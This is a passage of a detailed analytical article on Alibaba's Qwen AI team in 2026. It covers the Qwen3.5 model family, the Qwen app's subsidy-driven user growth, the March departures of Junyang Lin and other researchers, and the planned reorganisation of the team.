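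The outlook for chips was worse. Early in the year, Liu reported that US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese chipmakers couldn't produce enough to replace them. Washington had approved sales of the older H200, but Beijing had given Alibaba and a few other companies only conditional permission to buy it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. Lin's main reason for pessimism therefore still applied, and 20% remained a reasonable estimate.

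## How were Qwen's models and app doing just before the departures?

By most outside measures, Qwen was doing well when Lin resigned. His team had released eight Qwen3.5 models in just over two weeks, and the small ones were unusually capable for their size. The Qwen app had 203 million monthly active users in February, up from 31 million in January, after Alibaba spent billions of yuan on free drinks and other discounts. But a different part of Alibaba ran the app, and some executives were reportedly unhappy with Qwen3.5.

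### Eight models in two weeks

The team released its flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 16 February, the eve of the Lunar New Year. Three medium-sized models (122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B) followed on 24 February and four small ones (9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B) on 2 March, according to the project's GitHub page (Qwen, 2026). Press reports disagree about the size of the smallest model. *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit* (Haider, 2026) gave it 0.6 billion parameters, but Qwen's download page lists it as 0.8B. The smallest Qwen3 model had 0.6 billion, which may explain the mistake.

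In a name such as 397B-A17B, the first number is the total number of parameters, in billions, and the second is the number active for each token. The flagship therefore uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token. In each layer, a small network called the router picks ten experts to process the token, and an eleventh expert processes every token, according to Qwen's model card.

The 27B model and the four small ones have no "A" number because they use all their parameters for every token. The 27B model therefore does more calculation than the flagship, even though it is about a fifteenth of the size. The flagship suits a cloud company, which has enough GPUs to hold it and wants to serve many customers cheaply. Someone with a single computer is usually short of memory, so the 27B model is a better choice. Willison had heard good things about the 27B and 35B models for coding on Macs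 with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Attention, vision and training

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In standard "full" attention, the model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so doubling the text only doubles the work, but the summary can't hold every detail of a long document.

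In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses full attention, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026). The "gate" gradually fades old material out of the summary, and the "delta rule" corrects what is already there. If a document puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, simple linear attention would add "Thursday" on top of "Tuesday" and might retrieve a blend of the two. The delta rule subtracts the old answer before adding the new one. The full-attention layers can still find an exact earlier passage. Only 15 of the flagship's 60 layers use full attention, which takes more computation.

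Rival labs made different choices in models released around the same time. MiniMax M2.5, released five days before Qwen3.5, used full attention throughout for reliability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 used a method DeepSeek had developed.

The design made Qwen3.5 fast. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that the model generated text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Qwen3-Max has over a trillion parameters, so some of that gain comes from Qwen3.5's smaller size. The largest open Qwen3 model is a better comparison because it activates 22 billion parameters per token, close to Qwen3.5's 17 billion. Qwen3.5 was still 3.5 times as fast as that model at the shorter length and 7.2 times as fast at the longer one. One would expect linear attention to give an advantage that grows with the length of the text.

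The other big change was that the team trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together from an early stage, using trillions of tokens of mixed material, whereas Qwen3 had separate models for each. According to Alibaba (2026), the flagship could analyse videos up to two hours long, turn a hand-drawn sketch of a screen into working code and operate a phone or computer by looking at the display. This is close to what Lin had wanted from putting text and vision researchers together.

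The team attributed most of the post-training improvement to reinforcement learning on far more tasks and simulated environments. It tried to make these harder and more varied instead of aiming at particular tests. Qwen3.5 also supported 201 languages and dialects, up from 119, though Hugging Face warned that Qwen defines "support" generously and that quality may be poor in languages with little training data.

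### How good was the flagship?

Qwen published these scores against the leading models of the time:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.7 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 30.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.5 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
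| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 76.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| Terminal Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 52.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| MathVision (mathematics with pictures) | 88.6 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 | 84.2 |

This was a strong open model for February 2026. It performed about as well as Kimi K2.5, which had roughly two and a half times as many parameters, and it led the table in following instructions and in visual mathematics. The best American models were clearly ahead on expert questions and coding.

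Alibaba said the Qwen3.5 flagship matched Qwen3-Max. That seems fair on average, but the two had different strengths. Qwen3.5 scored more than twice as high as the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max on two tests of agents, Terminal Bench 2 (52.5 versus 22.5) and Tool Decathlon (38.3 versus 18.8). It scored slightly lower on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. So the progress was mostly in agents, where Lin had said the field was going.

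Agent scores also depend on the software around the model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with one method of clearing old search results from its context and 78.6 with another. That difference is larger than most gaps between companies in the table.

### Why the small models stood out

The 9B model came close to much larger ones on some tests. Qwen's model card compares it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 13 times as many parameters. The 9B model scored 81.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 80.1 for OpenAI's. But it was far behind on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, scoring 65.6 against 82.7.

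Independent results soon supported the general picture. The 9B model scored 32 and the 4B model 27 on the "Intelligence Index", which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The best competitor with under 10 billion parameters scored 16, the same as Qwen's 2B model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). On a test of reasoning about images, the firm's results for the 9B and 4B models were within a point of Qwen's own. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the 9B model needs about 6 gigabytes of memory and the 4B about 3, so they can run on ordinary laptops and some phones.

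One of two weaknesses Artificial Analysis also found was that the small models wrote extremely long answers. The 9B model, which fits easily on a laptop, produced about 260 million tokens in completing the index, while the flagship produced 86 million. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives a rough measure of computation. By that measure, the 9B model used about 1.6 times as much computation as the flagship and still scored lower.

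The small models also guessed too often. On a test of factual knowledge, the 9B model answered 14.7% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 82% of the rest, or about 70% of all questions, instead of declining to answer. The problem wasn't new, since the older Qwen3 4B model did slightly worse than its successor on this test. I expect any model this small to get few facts right, but training could still make it decline more of the questions it can't answer.

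### Praise from Musk, complaints from executives

On 2 March Elon Musk, who controls the rival AI company xAI, wrote on X that the small models had "impressive intelligence density". Lin replied "thx elon!" Musk presumably meant that the models were very capable for their number of parameters, which the independent results support. Willison tried the 9B, 4B and 2B models and found them "notably effective" for their size. He called the whole family "truly remarkable", though he hadn't yet spent much time with it.

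LatePost reported that some Alibaba executives weren't fully satisfied with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product", in Geopolitechs' translation. LatePost didn't name the executives or say what they thought was missing.

Executives may have found the Qwen3.5 release incomplete, since only the flagship was ready on 16 February and the team's GitHub page still promised a user guide "soon" after the small models came out. They may also have wanted a flagship that beat the American ones. Cheng wrote that Alibaba's closed flagship models were showing signs of strain against fast-improving rivals. A 9-billion-parameter model that beats everything its size is exciting for people who run models at home but less useful to a cloud business that wants to sell access to the best model available, so the executives and the developers could both have been right about Qwen3.5.

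### Who ran the app?

Lin didn't run the Qwen app, though many reports of his resignation cited its growth and some treated that growth as a reason his departure mattered so much. Alibaba divided the Tongyi Qianwen team in December 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Reshaped Chatbot Team to Expand AI in Consumer Apps, Sources Say*. The model developers stayed in Alibaba Cloud, while the application staff moved to a group under Jia Wu, who later led the Qwen app.

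The Qwen app launched on 17 November 2025. On 9 December Alibaba merged two units into the Qwen Consumer Business Group, with Jia Wu in charge, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba consolidates AI efforts into new Token Hub unit* (2026). The group also ran the Quark app, a web browser, an online reading service and AI hardware projects, as Dao Insights' *Alibaba moves to turn Qwen into an AI super app* describes. The group's job was to make Qwen an app people used every day, for shopping and travel as well as for questions.

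The app's user numbers are poor evidence of how well Lin's team was doing. A better model probably helps an app keep its users, but the February surge had a more obvious cause than model quality.

### The Lunar New Year campaign

China's big technology companies used the holiday to compete for chatbot users. Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan (about $437 million) campaign and gave Qwen users 25-yuan coupons, with no minimum purchase, for takeaway food, groceries, cinema tickets, flights or hotels. A user could ask the chatbot for a milk tea, choose from drinks it suggested at nearby shops and pay without leaving the app. Alibaba wanted people to get used to buying things through an AI agent, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026).

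People placed about 200 million orders, roughly half of them for drinks, including 55.2 million cups of milk tea. According to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), Morgan Stanley multiplied 200 million orders by 25 yuan to get an estimate of 5 billion yuan in subsidies, well above the announced budget. That estimate may be too high because it is based on every order using a full coupon.

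Pan and Chen, citing the tracking service AICPB, reported that the app's monthly users rose from 31.05 million in January to 203 million in February. That put Qwen third in the world, behind ChatGPT and ByteDance's Doubao. If the campaign brought in all 172 million extra users, Alibaba paid about 17 yuan for each based on its own budget, or 29 yuan based on Morgan Stanley's estimate.

ByteDance promoted Doubao by sponsoring the state broadcaster's New Year gala and offering 100,000 gifts, including robots and drones, plus cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan. Doubao handled 1.9 billion AI requests during the show. Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan to promote its chatbot, Yuanbao.

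Estimates of how many people used the apps vary enormously. The table also includes counts by QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm.

| Period | Measure | Qwen app | Doubao | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Monthly users | 31.05 million | – | AICPB |
| February 2026 | Monthly users | 203 million | – | AICPB |
| February 2026 | Monthly users on all platforms | Over 300 million | – | Alibaba |
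| February 2026 | Highest daily users | 30 million | Over 100 million | AICPB |
| February 2026 | Highest daily users | 73.5 million | 144.5 million | QuestMobile |
| May 2026 | Monthly users | 167 million | 382 million | QuestMobile |

The sixfold jump in monthly users is probably the least reliable part of this account. News reports in mid-January, such as Internet Info Agency (2026), already gave the app over 100 million monthly users across phones and computers. Alibaba Cloud later reported over 300 million for February "across all platforms", which would be about three times as many. AICPB counted only mobile app users, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all of it.

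Based on AICPB's own numbers, most of the app's 203 million users in February also appear to have barely used it. The app had at most 30 million users on any day, so they opened it on at most about four days each, on average. The true average must be lower, because the app had under 10 million daily users at the start of the month.

### What happened when the free tea ran out?

Qwen's daily use fell after the holiday, but at first it fell less than that of its competitors Doubao and Yuanbao, according to AICPB data reported by Pan and Goh. Qwen still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, which AICPB credited to its focus on practical, everyday tasks. Morgan Stanley was more sceptical because Alibaba had repeatedly extended the coupons. They were valid until 3 March, the day Lin resigned, so nobody could yet tell how many people would stay without them.

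Morgan Stanley also found that the average Qwen user's daily time in the app fell from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to a low of 3 minutes, while Doubao's average fell only from 10.2 to 8.7. Some of Qwen's decline came from the millions of people who arrived to order one drink, and it doesn't show that existing users lost interest. But many newcomers had little reason to return. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told NPR that he got his milk tea, stopped using Qwen and went back to Doubao.

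The May figures are a better test of the campaign because the coupons had ended more than two months earlier. Qwen had 167 million monthly users, ahead of DeepSeek's 130 million, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). The Qwen figure came from QuestMobile, so it isn't directly comparable with AICPB's 203 million for February. Still, it is too high for the campaign to have been a complete waste. Alibaba had bought a solid second place in China, but Doubao had more than twice as many users. LatePost's judgement in March that the holiday campaign hadn't done much to close the gap with Doubao still looked right.

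## Who left Qwen, and when?

Junyang Lin, Bowen Yu and Kaixin Li left Qwen in early March 2026. Binyuan Hui had left in January, but a farewell he posted in March led some outlets to report that he left with the others. 36Kr reported that several younger researchers also resigned, but did not name them or say how many there were. The people known to have left were a small part of the core team but a much larger part of its leadership.

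### From the resignation to the staff letter

Lin submitted his resignation on the afternoon of Tuesday 3 March, according to Geopolitechs' translation of a LatePost report. A few colleagues heard soon afterwards, and one reportedly broke down in tears. Most of the team seems to have found out from X. Lin posted there at 00:11 on 4 March in Beijing, which was 11:11 on 3 March in New York, so American accounts often date the post to 3 March. Haider dated it earlier still, to the day Lin replied to Elon Musk, which was 2 March in the US.

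| Beijing time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, afternoon | Lin submits his resignation | LatePost, in Geopolitechs |
| 4 March, 00:11 | Lin announces on X that he is stepping down | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
| 4 March, about 13:00 | Alibaba's chief executive meets the team | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
| 4 March, about 14:00 | Lin tells colleagues in a private post to keep working as planned | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
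| 4 March | Yu resigns | Caixin |
| 5 March | Alibaba confirms Lin's departure in a letter to staff | Reuters |

For more than a day, outsiders couldn't tell whether Lin was leaving Alibaba or only the Qwen team. His post didn't mention Alibaba, and Taibo's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026) suggested he might be moving to another part of the company. Cheng reported that Lin hadn't settled the details with Alibaba and that senior managers were still talking to him. In a message that afternoon, Lin told colleagues everything was fine but didn't say whether he would come back.

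Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation in a letter of 5 March, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*, which cites The Information. Lin's last day was reportedly 7 March.

### Bowen Yu and Kaixin Li

Yu led Qwen's post-training. He had joined DAMO Academy in 2022, after a PhD at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. LatePost first reported his resignation, and Pan and Chen credited it in their Reuters story. Yu didn't respond to Reuters. About a week later, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* reported his new job, which is better evidence that he had left. Tech Buzz China's profile, *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026), says he started at ByteDance on 12 March.

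Sources disagree on when Yu left. Zhang gave 2 March, which would mean Yu left before Lin. Reuters and Caixin put his resignation on 4 March, so 2 March is probably a mistake. But 4 March may only be the day his departure became official. Hao Zhou, his reported replacement, was already at Tongyi Lab, and Yu started at ByteDance eight days later, so it seems unlikely that he decided to leave only after reading Lin's post.

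Kaixin Li linked his exit to Lin's. He wrote that Lin had been the driving force behind a possible Qwen base in Singapore and added, as Haider quotes him, "Now that he's gone, there's no reason left to stay." Recode China AI calls the same person "Lin Kaixin".

News reports described Li as a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to Qwen's vision and coding models. On his website, Li described himself as a PhD student at the National University of Singapore and a research intern at Qwen, supervised by Hui. The page is undated, so he may have taken a permanent job later. If he was still an intern, Qwen lost a promising young researcher but not a team leader, and 36Kr's figure for the core team may not have included him. His position would also help explain why Singapore mattered so much to him, since Hui had already left and an office there may have been his best chance of staying with Qwen after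 his studies.

### Why Hui seemed to leave in March

Hui was born in 1999 and joined DAMO Academy in 2022 with a master's degree from Tianjin University. He later led Qwen's coding models. His post, "bye qwen, me too", seemed to announce that he was resigning alongside his boss, and several outlets read it that way. Zhang and Xing listed him among the members who announced their departures after Lin, and The Decoder wrote that he and others "followed him out the door".

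According to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Tech Lead Steps Down After Major Model Push*, the technology news site TechCrunch noticed that Hui's X profile now described him as a former member of the Qwen team, but couldn't tell when he had changed the profile or whether he had left Alibaba.

LatePost reported that Hui left in January to join Meta and that Lin then took over the coding team himself, which would explain why his recruitment posts in late February were for Qwen's coding agent. Reuters also reported that Hui left in January. It cited LatePost for Yu's resignation but not for Hui's, which suggests that it had another source or considered the matter settled. Caixin's sentence about Hui is almost identical to Reuters', so it adds little independent support.

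January is therefore the better date for Hui's departure, and his March post was most likely a late public goodbye. By the time he posted, the coding team had been without him for more than a month, and Lin had been covering for him. Counting Hui as a March exit wrongly suggests that Qwen's technical lead and its heads of post-training and coding all left within a day or two.

### The younger researchers

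The claim that other people resigned with Lin rests on a single sentence by 36Kr. In Cheng's English version, "several" younger researchers reportedly submitted resignation letters on the same day. The Decoder has "a number of" younger researchers, and the machine translation that Willison used has "many". All three accounts rely on 36Kr, so they don't independently confirm the resignations or their number.

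36Kr had a detailed account of that day's all-hands meeting and quotes from several members of the team, so it probably heard of real resignations. But not everyone who resigned necessarily left. Lin submitted his resignation on 3 March and still hadn't agreed terms with Alibaba the next day. Some of the younger people could have changed their minds, particularly as managers were promising the team more resources.

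### People who were upset but stayed

Other Qwen contributors posted about Lin without announcing that they were leaving. Taibo quoted one of them, Cheng Chen, who also helped maintain ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. Chen was heartbroken, believed that leaving wasn't Lin's choice, and couldn't imagine Qwen without him.

Chujie Zheng's post was easier to misread. Cheng quoted its line "Qwen is nothing without its people" without Zheng's name, right after reporting the younger researchers' resignation letters, so readers would probably assume the writer was one of those resigning. But the line is borrowed from OpenAI employees, who posted it about their own company in November 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman. They were demanding his return, and most of them were still at OpenAI after he got his job back. The line is a protest slogan, and people who use it may well intend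 to stay.

According to Zheng's website, Zheng joined Qwen as a researcher in October 2024, worked on its early reasoning models, and wrote papers with both Lin and Yu. The latest news on the site is from March 2025, so the site doesn't show whether Zheng was still at Qwen a year later.

### Who was on the April author list?

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which the Qwen team published in April, is a better source. It describes a model that handles text, images, sound and video, and credits 187 people, 38 of them as core contributors. The credits include Zheng but not Lin, Yu, Hui or Kaixin Li.

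The core contributors include Dayiheng Liu, Qwen's reinforcement learning lead. At the all-hands meeting, Liu had represented the employees who questioned management about the reorganisation. The other contributors include a Cheng Chen, but the name is common, so this could be someone else.

An author list doesn't reliably show who was still on staff, because teams often credit people for work they did before leaving, and many Qwen employees would have had nothing to do with this model. But Lin was an author of an earlier Qwen paper on audio, so his absence from this one suggests that the team dropped people who had left. The team also tested competing speech systems in March, so the work continued after the resignations became news, or at least through the month of the resignations. Zheng and Liu therefore probably stayed at least into the spring.

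The list also gives a rough idea of how much of the older team remained. In 2025 Zheng was the first author of a paper on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method. All of its first ten authors except Yu are on the April list. The sample is small, but more of them would probably be missing if Yu had taken his colleagues with him.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. The first Qwen report, from 2023, had 48 authors, and 22 of those names appear again in the April 2026 author list, though a few may belong to different people. The 22 include Rui Men and An Yang, who worked with Lin on M6. Of the other 26, Chang Zhou and probably others left well before March, and some may not have worked on this model.

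### Was it an exodus?

On 5 March, CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) called the departures an "executive exodus". The next day, Alibaba denied that Qwen faced mass resignations and said the team was stable, according to Yicai Global (2026).

Lin, Yu and Li made up less than 3% of a core team of slightly more than 100. If 36Kr's "several" younger researchers were five people, and all of them left, the departures would total eight, or just under 8% of the team. If they were ten, the total would be 13, or nearly 13%. Five and ten are guesses, but most of the team could have left only if dozens of departures went unreported, which the April author list makes hard to believe.

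The departures were still much more than normal turnover. A team of 100 that loses 12% of its people a year loses about one a month, and Qwen lost at least three in a few days. Alibaba denied "mass resignations", but the term is vague enough that the denial could be true even though several people left. The company also had an obvious interest in calming staff and customers.

The word "exodus" better describes the departures of Qwen's senior researchers over a longer period. Caixin Global (2026) used it for Tongyi Lab's staff losses over two years, in an AI-generated summary that mentions moves to ByteDance and Meta. Hui, Yu and Lin left within a span of just over two months, and Chang Zhou had left in 2024. All four co-wrote the first Qwen report.

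Losing so many leaders is harder for a small team. Cheng reported that Seed, ByteDance's model-building division, had close to 2,000 employees, so it would have had far more candidates to replace a technical lead and two other senior researchers. Qwen appears from the outside to have kept most of its researchers, but it had to replace much of their leadership.

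## How was the Qwen team to be reorganised?

Tongyi Lab planned to split the Qwen team into separate groups for pre-training, post-training and different types of data, and to merge some of these groups with other teams in the lab. Lin would have managed less than before. He had spent the previous year arguing that people at every stage of training should work more closely together instead. LatePost and 36Kr reported the plan on 4 March, citing unnamed sources. Neither gave a starting date or a full list of who would run the new groups.

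### One team or several

Under Lin, Qwen had its own pre-training, post-training and infrastructure staff, according to Cheng. Infrastructure engineers write the software that spreads a training run over many GPUs and keeps it going when some fail. The team made language, vision and coding models, and later image generators and speech models. LatePost described this structure as vertically integrated, because one team did nearly everything a model needed. A member of Tongyi Lab told LatePost that before the AI boom of 2023 the team had developed with fairly little notice inside Alibaba and few interruptions, which may be why it became so self-contained.

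The plan called for "horizontal" teams, each doing one kind of work for many models. In Geopolitechs' translation, LatePost listed pre-training, post-training, text and multimodal among the teams. 36Kr listed pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and reported that these units would merge with other teams, including those behind Wan and the lab's Bailing speech models. Everyone would stay in Tongyi Lab under Jingren Zhou.

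Both lists mix stages of training with types of data, so it's unclear where some people would have gone. Someone who post-trains a vision model could belong to the post-training team or to the visual understanding team.

It's also unclear how far the plan had got. Geopolitechs' translation of LatePost's report says Lin's remit had already shrunk, while City News Service's *Tech Chief of Alibaba's Qwen Team Abruptly Steps Down* (2026), a summary of the same report, says it would be cut significantly. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page cites a company source who said Alibaba Cloud aimed to "spin off" Qwen. This is probably a translation problem, since the Chinese word *chaifen* can mean either "split up" or "spin off", and LatePost reported that all the new teams would stay in the lab.

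### An imagined release

Suppose Qwen is about to release a model that books train tickets by looking at a phone's screen, and testers find that it often picks the wrong date because it can't read small grey numbers.

In the old structure, the post-training group tells the pre-training group about the problem. The pre-training group finds that its data contains few detailed screenshots and adds more. Detailed images use more tokens, so the infrastructure group adjusts the software to handle longer inputs. Then the groups retrain the model. All three answer to Lin, who can delay another model to make room for this one.

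In the new structure, the pre-training team has already handed over the model and started on the next one. The post-training team can give the model more practice with screenshots, but that may not help much if the model never learned to see small text. The post-training team therefore asks the visual understanding team for better images, the pre-training team for another run, and a shared infrastructure group for the software change. Each of those teams also has requests from other projects. If they can't agree on which requests come first, Jingren Zhou, who is also responsible for the whole cloud business's technology, has to decide.

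The new structure works better if Wan's image generator also has trouble with small text, because the specialists can solve the problem once for both models. In the old structure, Wan's engineers might never hear about Qwen's solution. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a lab's hardest problems involve all the stages of one model or the same stage in many models.

### Why Lin wanted the stages together

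LatePost reported that Lin had repeatedly called for closer links between the pre-training, post-training, infrastructure and training teams. This makes technical sense because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if a model never succeeds at a task. Post-training researchers often discover such gaps first, but fixing them may require changes to pre-training. Reinforcement learning also places heavy demands on infrastructure, especially for agents, which need simulated environments to practise in.

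Lin made a similar argument about types of data. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that from 2025 he tried to bring together the people working on language, images, video and code, to make training more efficient. *The Future of Qwen* (Lin, 2025) set out the long-term goal of a generalist agent that could work with all of these, as well as speech and tools. According to AI Engineer, Lin emphasised that a model must not get worse at language, reasoning or acting as an agent when it gains a new ability such as vision. A separate vision team might accept slightly worse reasoning in exchange for much better vision, a loss that people responsible for the whole model are more likely to notice.

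The best evidence that Lin's approach worked is Qwen3.5, which was trained on text and images together and did well on visual mathematics. But one good model isn't enough to show that specialised teams would have done worse.

Alibaba kept the technical goal after Lin left. At the company's cloud conference in September 2026, Dayiheng Liu made his first appearance as Qwen's new head and presented a roadmap that included unifying all types of data, according to DoNews' *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). So the disagreement was probably more about how to organise the people building a single model for everything than about whether to build one.

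### The case for specialised teams

The strongest practical argument for pooling staff is that Qwen had so few. If slightly more than 100 people were spread evenly over three functions (pre-training, post-training and infrastructure) and five kinds of model (language, vision, code, image generation and speech), there would be about seven people for each combination. The real distribution was surely uneven, and many people must have worked on several models. But a group of seven can't have an expert on everything, and it would struggle if two of them left. A larger post-training team could have someone who works only on scoring answers, for example.

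Sharing GPUs also lets teams do training runs that are too large for either team alone. For example, if Qwen and Wan each had 500 GPUs and each wanted to do a run that needs 800, they could pool their GPUs and take turns. But Qwen might then have to wait for Wan, and a manager above both teams would have to decide who goes first.

Qwen and Wan do share some engineering problems. Jingren Zhou (2026) drew on the development of both to discuss the difficulties of building large models in *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, the abstract of a talk to database researchers. He also described designing systems together to improve training, post-training and inference (running the finished model). That is close to what Lin wanted, and it suggests that a shared infrastructure group needn't be distant from the teams building the models.

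Lin's case seems stronger for pre-training and post-training, because the two depend heavily on each other and a team of 100 can coordinate them without much bureaucracy. Management had a better case for combining infrastructure and image generation, where Alibaba was paying two groups to do similar work.

### What ByteDance and Tencent did

Alibaba's competitors organised their model teams in different ways. LatePost reported that ByteDance organised work on its main Doubao models by stage, with pre-training separate from post-training. Tencent became more integrated in 2025 and put both model training and infrastructure under Shunyu Yao, who had been on the January panel with Lin. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary, Meta also separates the two stages, and this separation is common in the industry.

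ByteDance is a poor example for Alibaba to follow because its Seed division is so much bigger. Seed can give each stage a large team and still have several teams compete on the same kind of model, as LatePost reported it does. Tencent's arrangement is more like the one Lin wanted, but in March 2026 it was too new to show much about how well it worked.

The timing of Alibaba's plan was unusual. LatePost observed that companies often reorganise their model teams after a clear setback, but Qwen had a good reputation and fairly high morale. Alibaba had also made fewer such changes than its competitors over the previous year or two.

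### Where Qwen overlapped with other teams

Qwen's growth had brought it into areas where Alibaba already had other people. LatePost described four overlaps, in Geopolitechs' translation:

| Area | Qwen team | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | Qwen-Image | Wan |
| Speech | Qwen's speech models | Bailing |
| Robotics | Models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements | A Tongyi Lab team under Xu Zhuhong |
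| Infrastructure | Its own group, from mid-2025 | PAI, Alibaba Cloud's AI platform |

PAI had done most of Qwen's infrastructure work, but it also served several other teams in the lab and so had reason to build what most of them needed. Qwen3.5 mixed two kinds of attention and was trained in large numbers of simulated environments, so it may well have needed software that nobody else at Alibaba wanted yet. According to Caixin's summary, Lin also wanted the team's infrastructure to be more independent. But a second infrastructure group meant hiring more engineers for work that PAI was already supposed to do, at a time when Qwen was short of staff.

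The overlap with Wan is harder to blame on Lin. His team built Qwen-Image only after its proposed merger with Wan fell through, and it is unclear from the published accounts who rejected the merger or would have led the combined team. Both the failed proposal and the lab's later plan would have brought Qwen's image researchers together with Wan's, but only the proposal would have kept them with Qwen's language researchers.

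Management itself seems to have created at least one overlap. Lu (2026) reported in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* that Alibaba used a "racehorse" system, in which several teams try different approaches to the same important project. This wastes some effort, but it is reasonable when nobody knows which approach will work. Lu's source said Lin was competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor at Singapore Management University who joined Alibaba in February 2025 to work on multimodal models and agents for consumer apps.

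Hoi moved to Tongyi Lab in September 2025 to build models for multimodal interaction and, like Lin, reported to Jingren Zhou. LatePost's account of the robotics overlap uses the name Xu Zhuhong, which is almost certainly Hoi's Chinese name. Qwen had been making vision models for some time when he arrived, so in this case management added a second team in an area where Qwen already worked. Lu's source said Hoi's results had been disappointing, while Lin's team had delivered Qwen3.5.

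This account comes from one unnamed insider. If it is right, duplication alone can't explain the plan, because Alibaba's leaders were willing to fund duplication when they had chosen it. They may have objected more to a team expanding on its own initiative. LatePost described this kind of tension between planning from above and exploration by small teams. The same insider expected Hao Zhou, newly hired from Google DeepMind, to be the next competitor in the race.

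### Who is Hao Zhou?

Hao Zhou was an undergraduate at the University of Science and Technology of China, then moved to the US and finished his doctorate at Wisconsin–Madison in 2019. His LinkedIn profile lists three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to several versions of the Gemini models. For Gemini 3.0 he led work on multi-step reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason and use tools over a long task. Qwen was trying to improve the same skills in its agents.

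TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) supports part of his own LinkedIn profile, reporting that Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0 named him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy in Gemini's apps. That experience was also relevant because Qwen's small models often guessed.

A Qwen insider told 36Kr that he worked briefly at Quark, part of Alibaba's consumer business, in January 2026 before transferring to Tongyi Lab. Recode China AI reported that Jingren Zhou had personally recruited him, and compared the hire to ByteDance and Tencent's recruitment of researchers from Silicon Valley. It isn't clear whether Jingren Zhou recruited him from Google or from Quark. Hoi had also moved from consumer apps to the lab a few months earlier.

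Bowen Yu had run post-training as part of Lin's team, but Hao Zhou reported to Jingren Zhou, as Lin did. If Hao Zhou took over post-training and kept that reporting line, Lin would lose control of one of the two main phases of training, even if the lab changed nothing else. Recode China AI reported that Lin did not accept the new arrangement easily.

Reports in the first week of March disagreed about whether the role of the researcher hired from DeepMind was settled and how broad it was. 36Kr was less definite than LatePost. It reported that many employees expected him to lead post-training, but didn't confirm rumours that he would take over Lin's whole team. The next day, KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* again reported that he was replacing Yu, citing unnamed sources.

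*消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (Liang Yang, 2026), a later Chinese news item about Liu's promotion, cited LatePost as reporting that in March Liu ran pre-training and was temporarily looking after post-training and coding too. Jingren Zhou was acting as head of Qwen. The simplest explanation is that Alibaba had chosen Hao Zhou for post-training but hadn't settled the details when Yu left, so Liu filled in. If the report is right, one person was in charge of both pre-training and post-training just after Lin's departure, despite the plan to separate them.

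Hao Zhou did lead post-training, as reported, and he was still in that job in November 2026, when Alibaba denied a rumour that he had left. The reports that he would take charge of all of Qwen were wrong. Alibaba gave that job to Liu after several more reorganisations, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

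## Why did Lin resign?

Lin has not publicly explained why he left Alibaba. The most likely reason is that the reorganisation would have reduced his authority and split up a team he wanted to integrate further. Pressure to earn money from Qwen probably made his position harder. This is an inference from what unnamed insiders told reporters, and several other explanations have some support.

### What Lin has said

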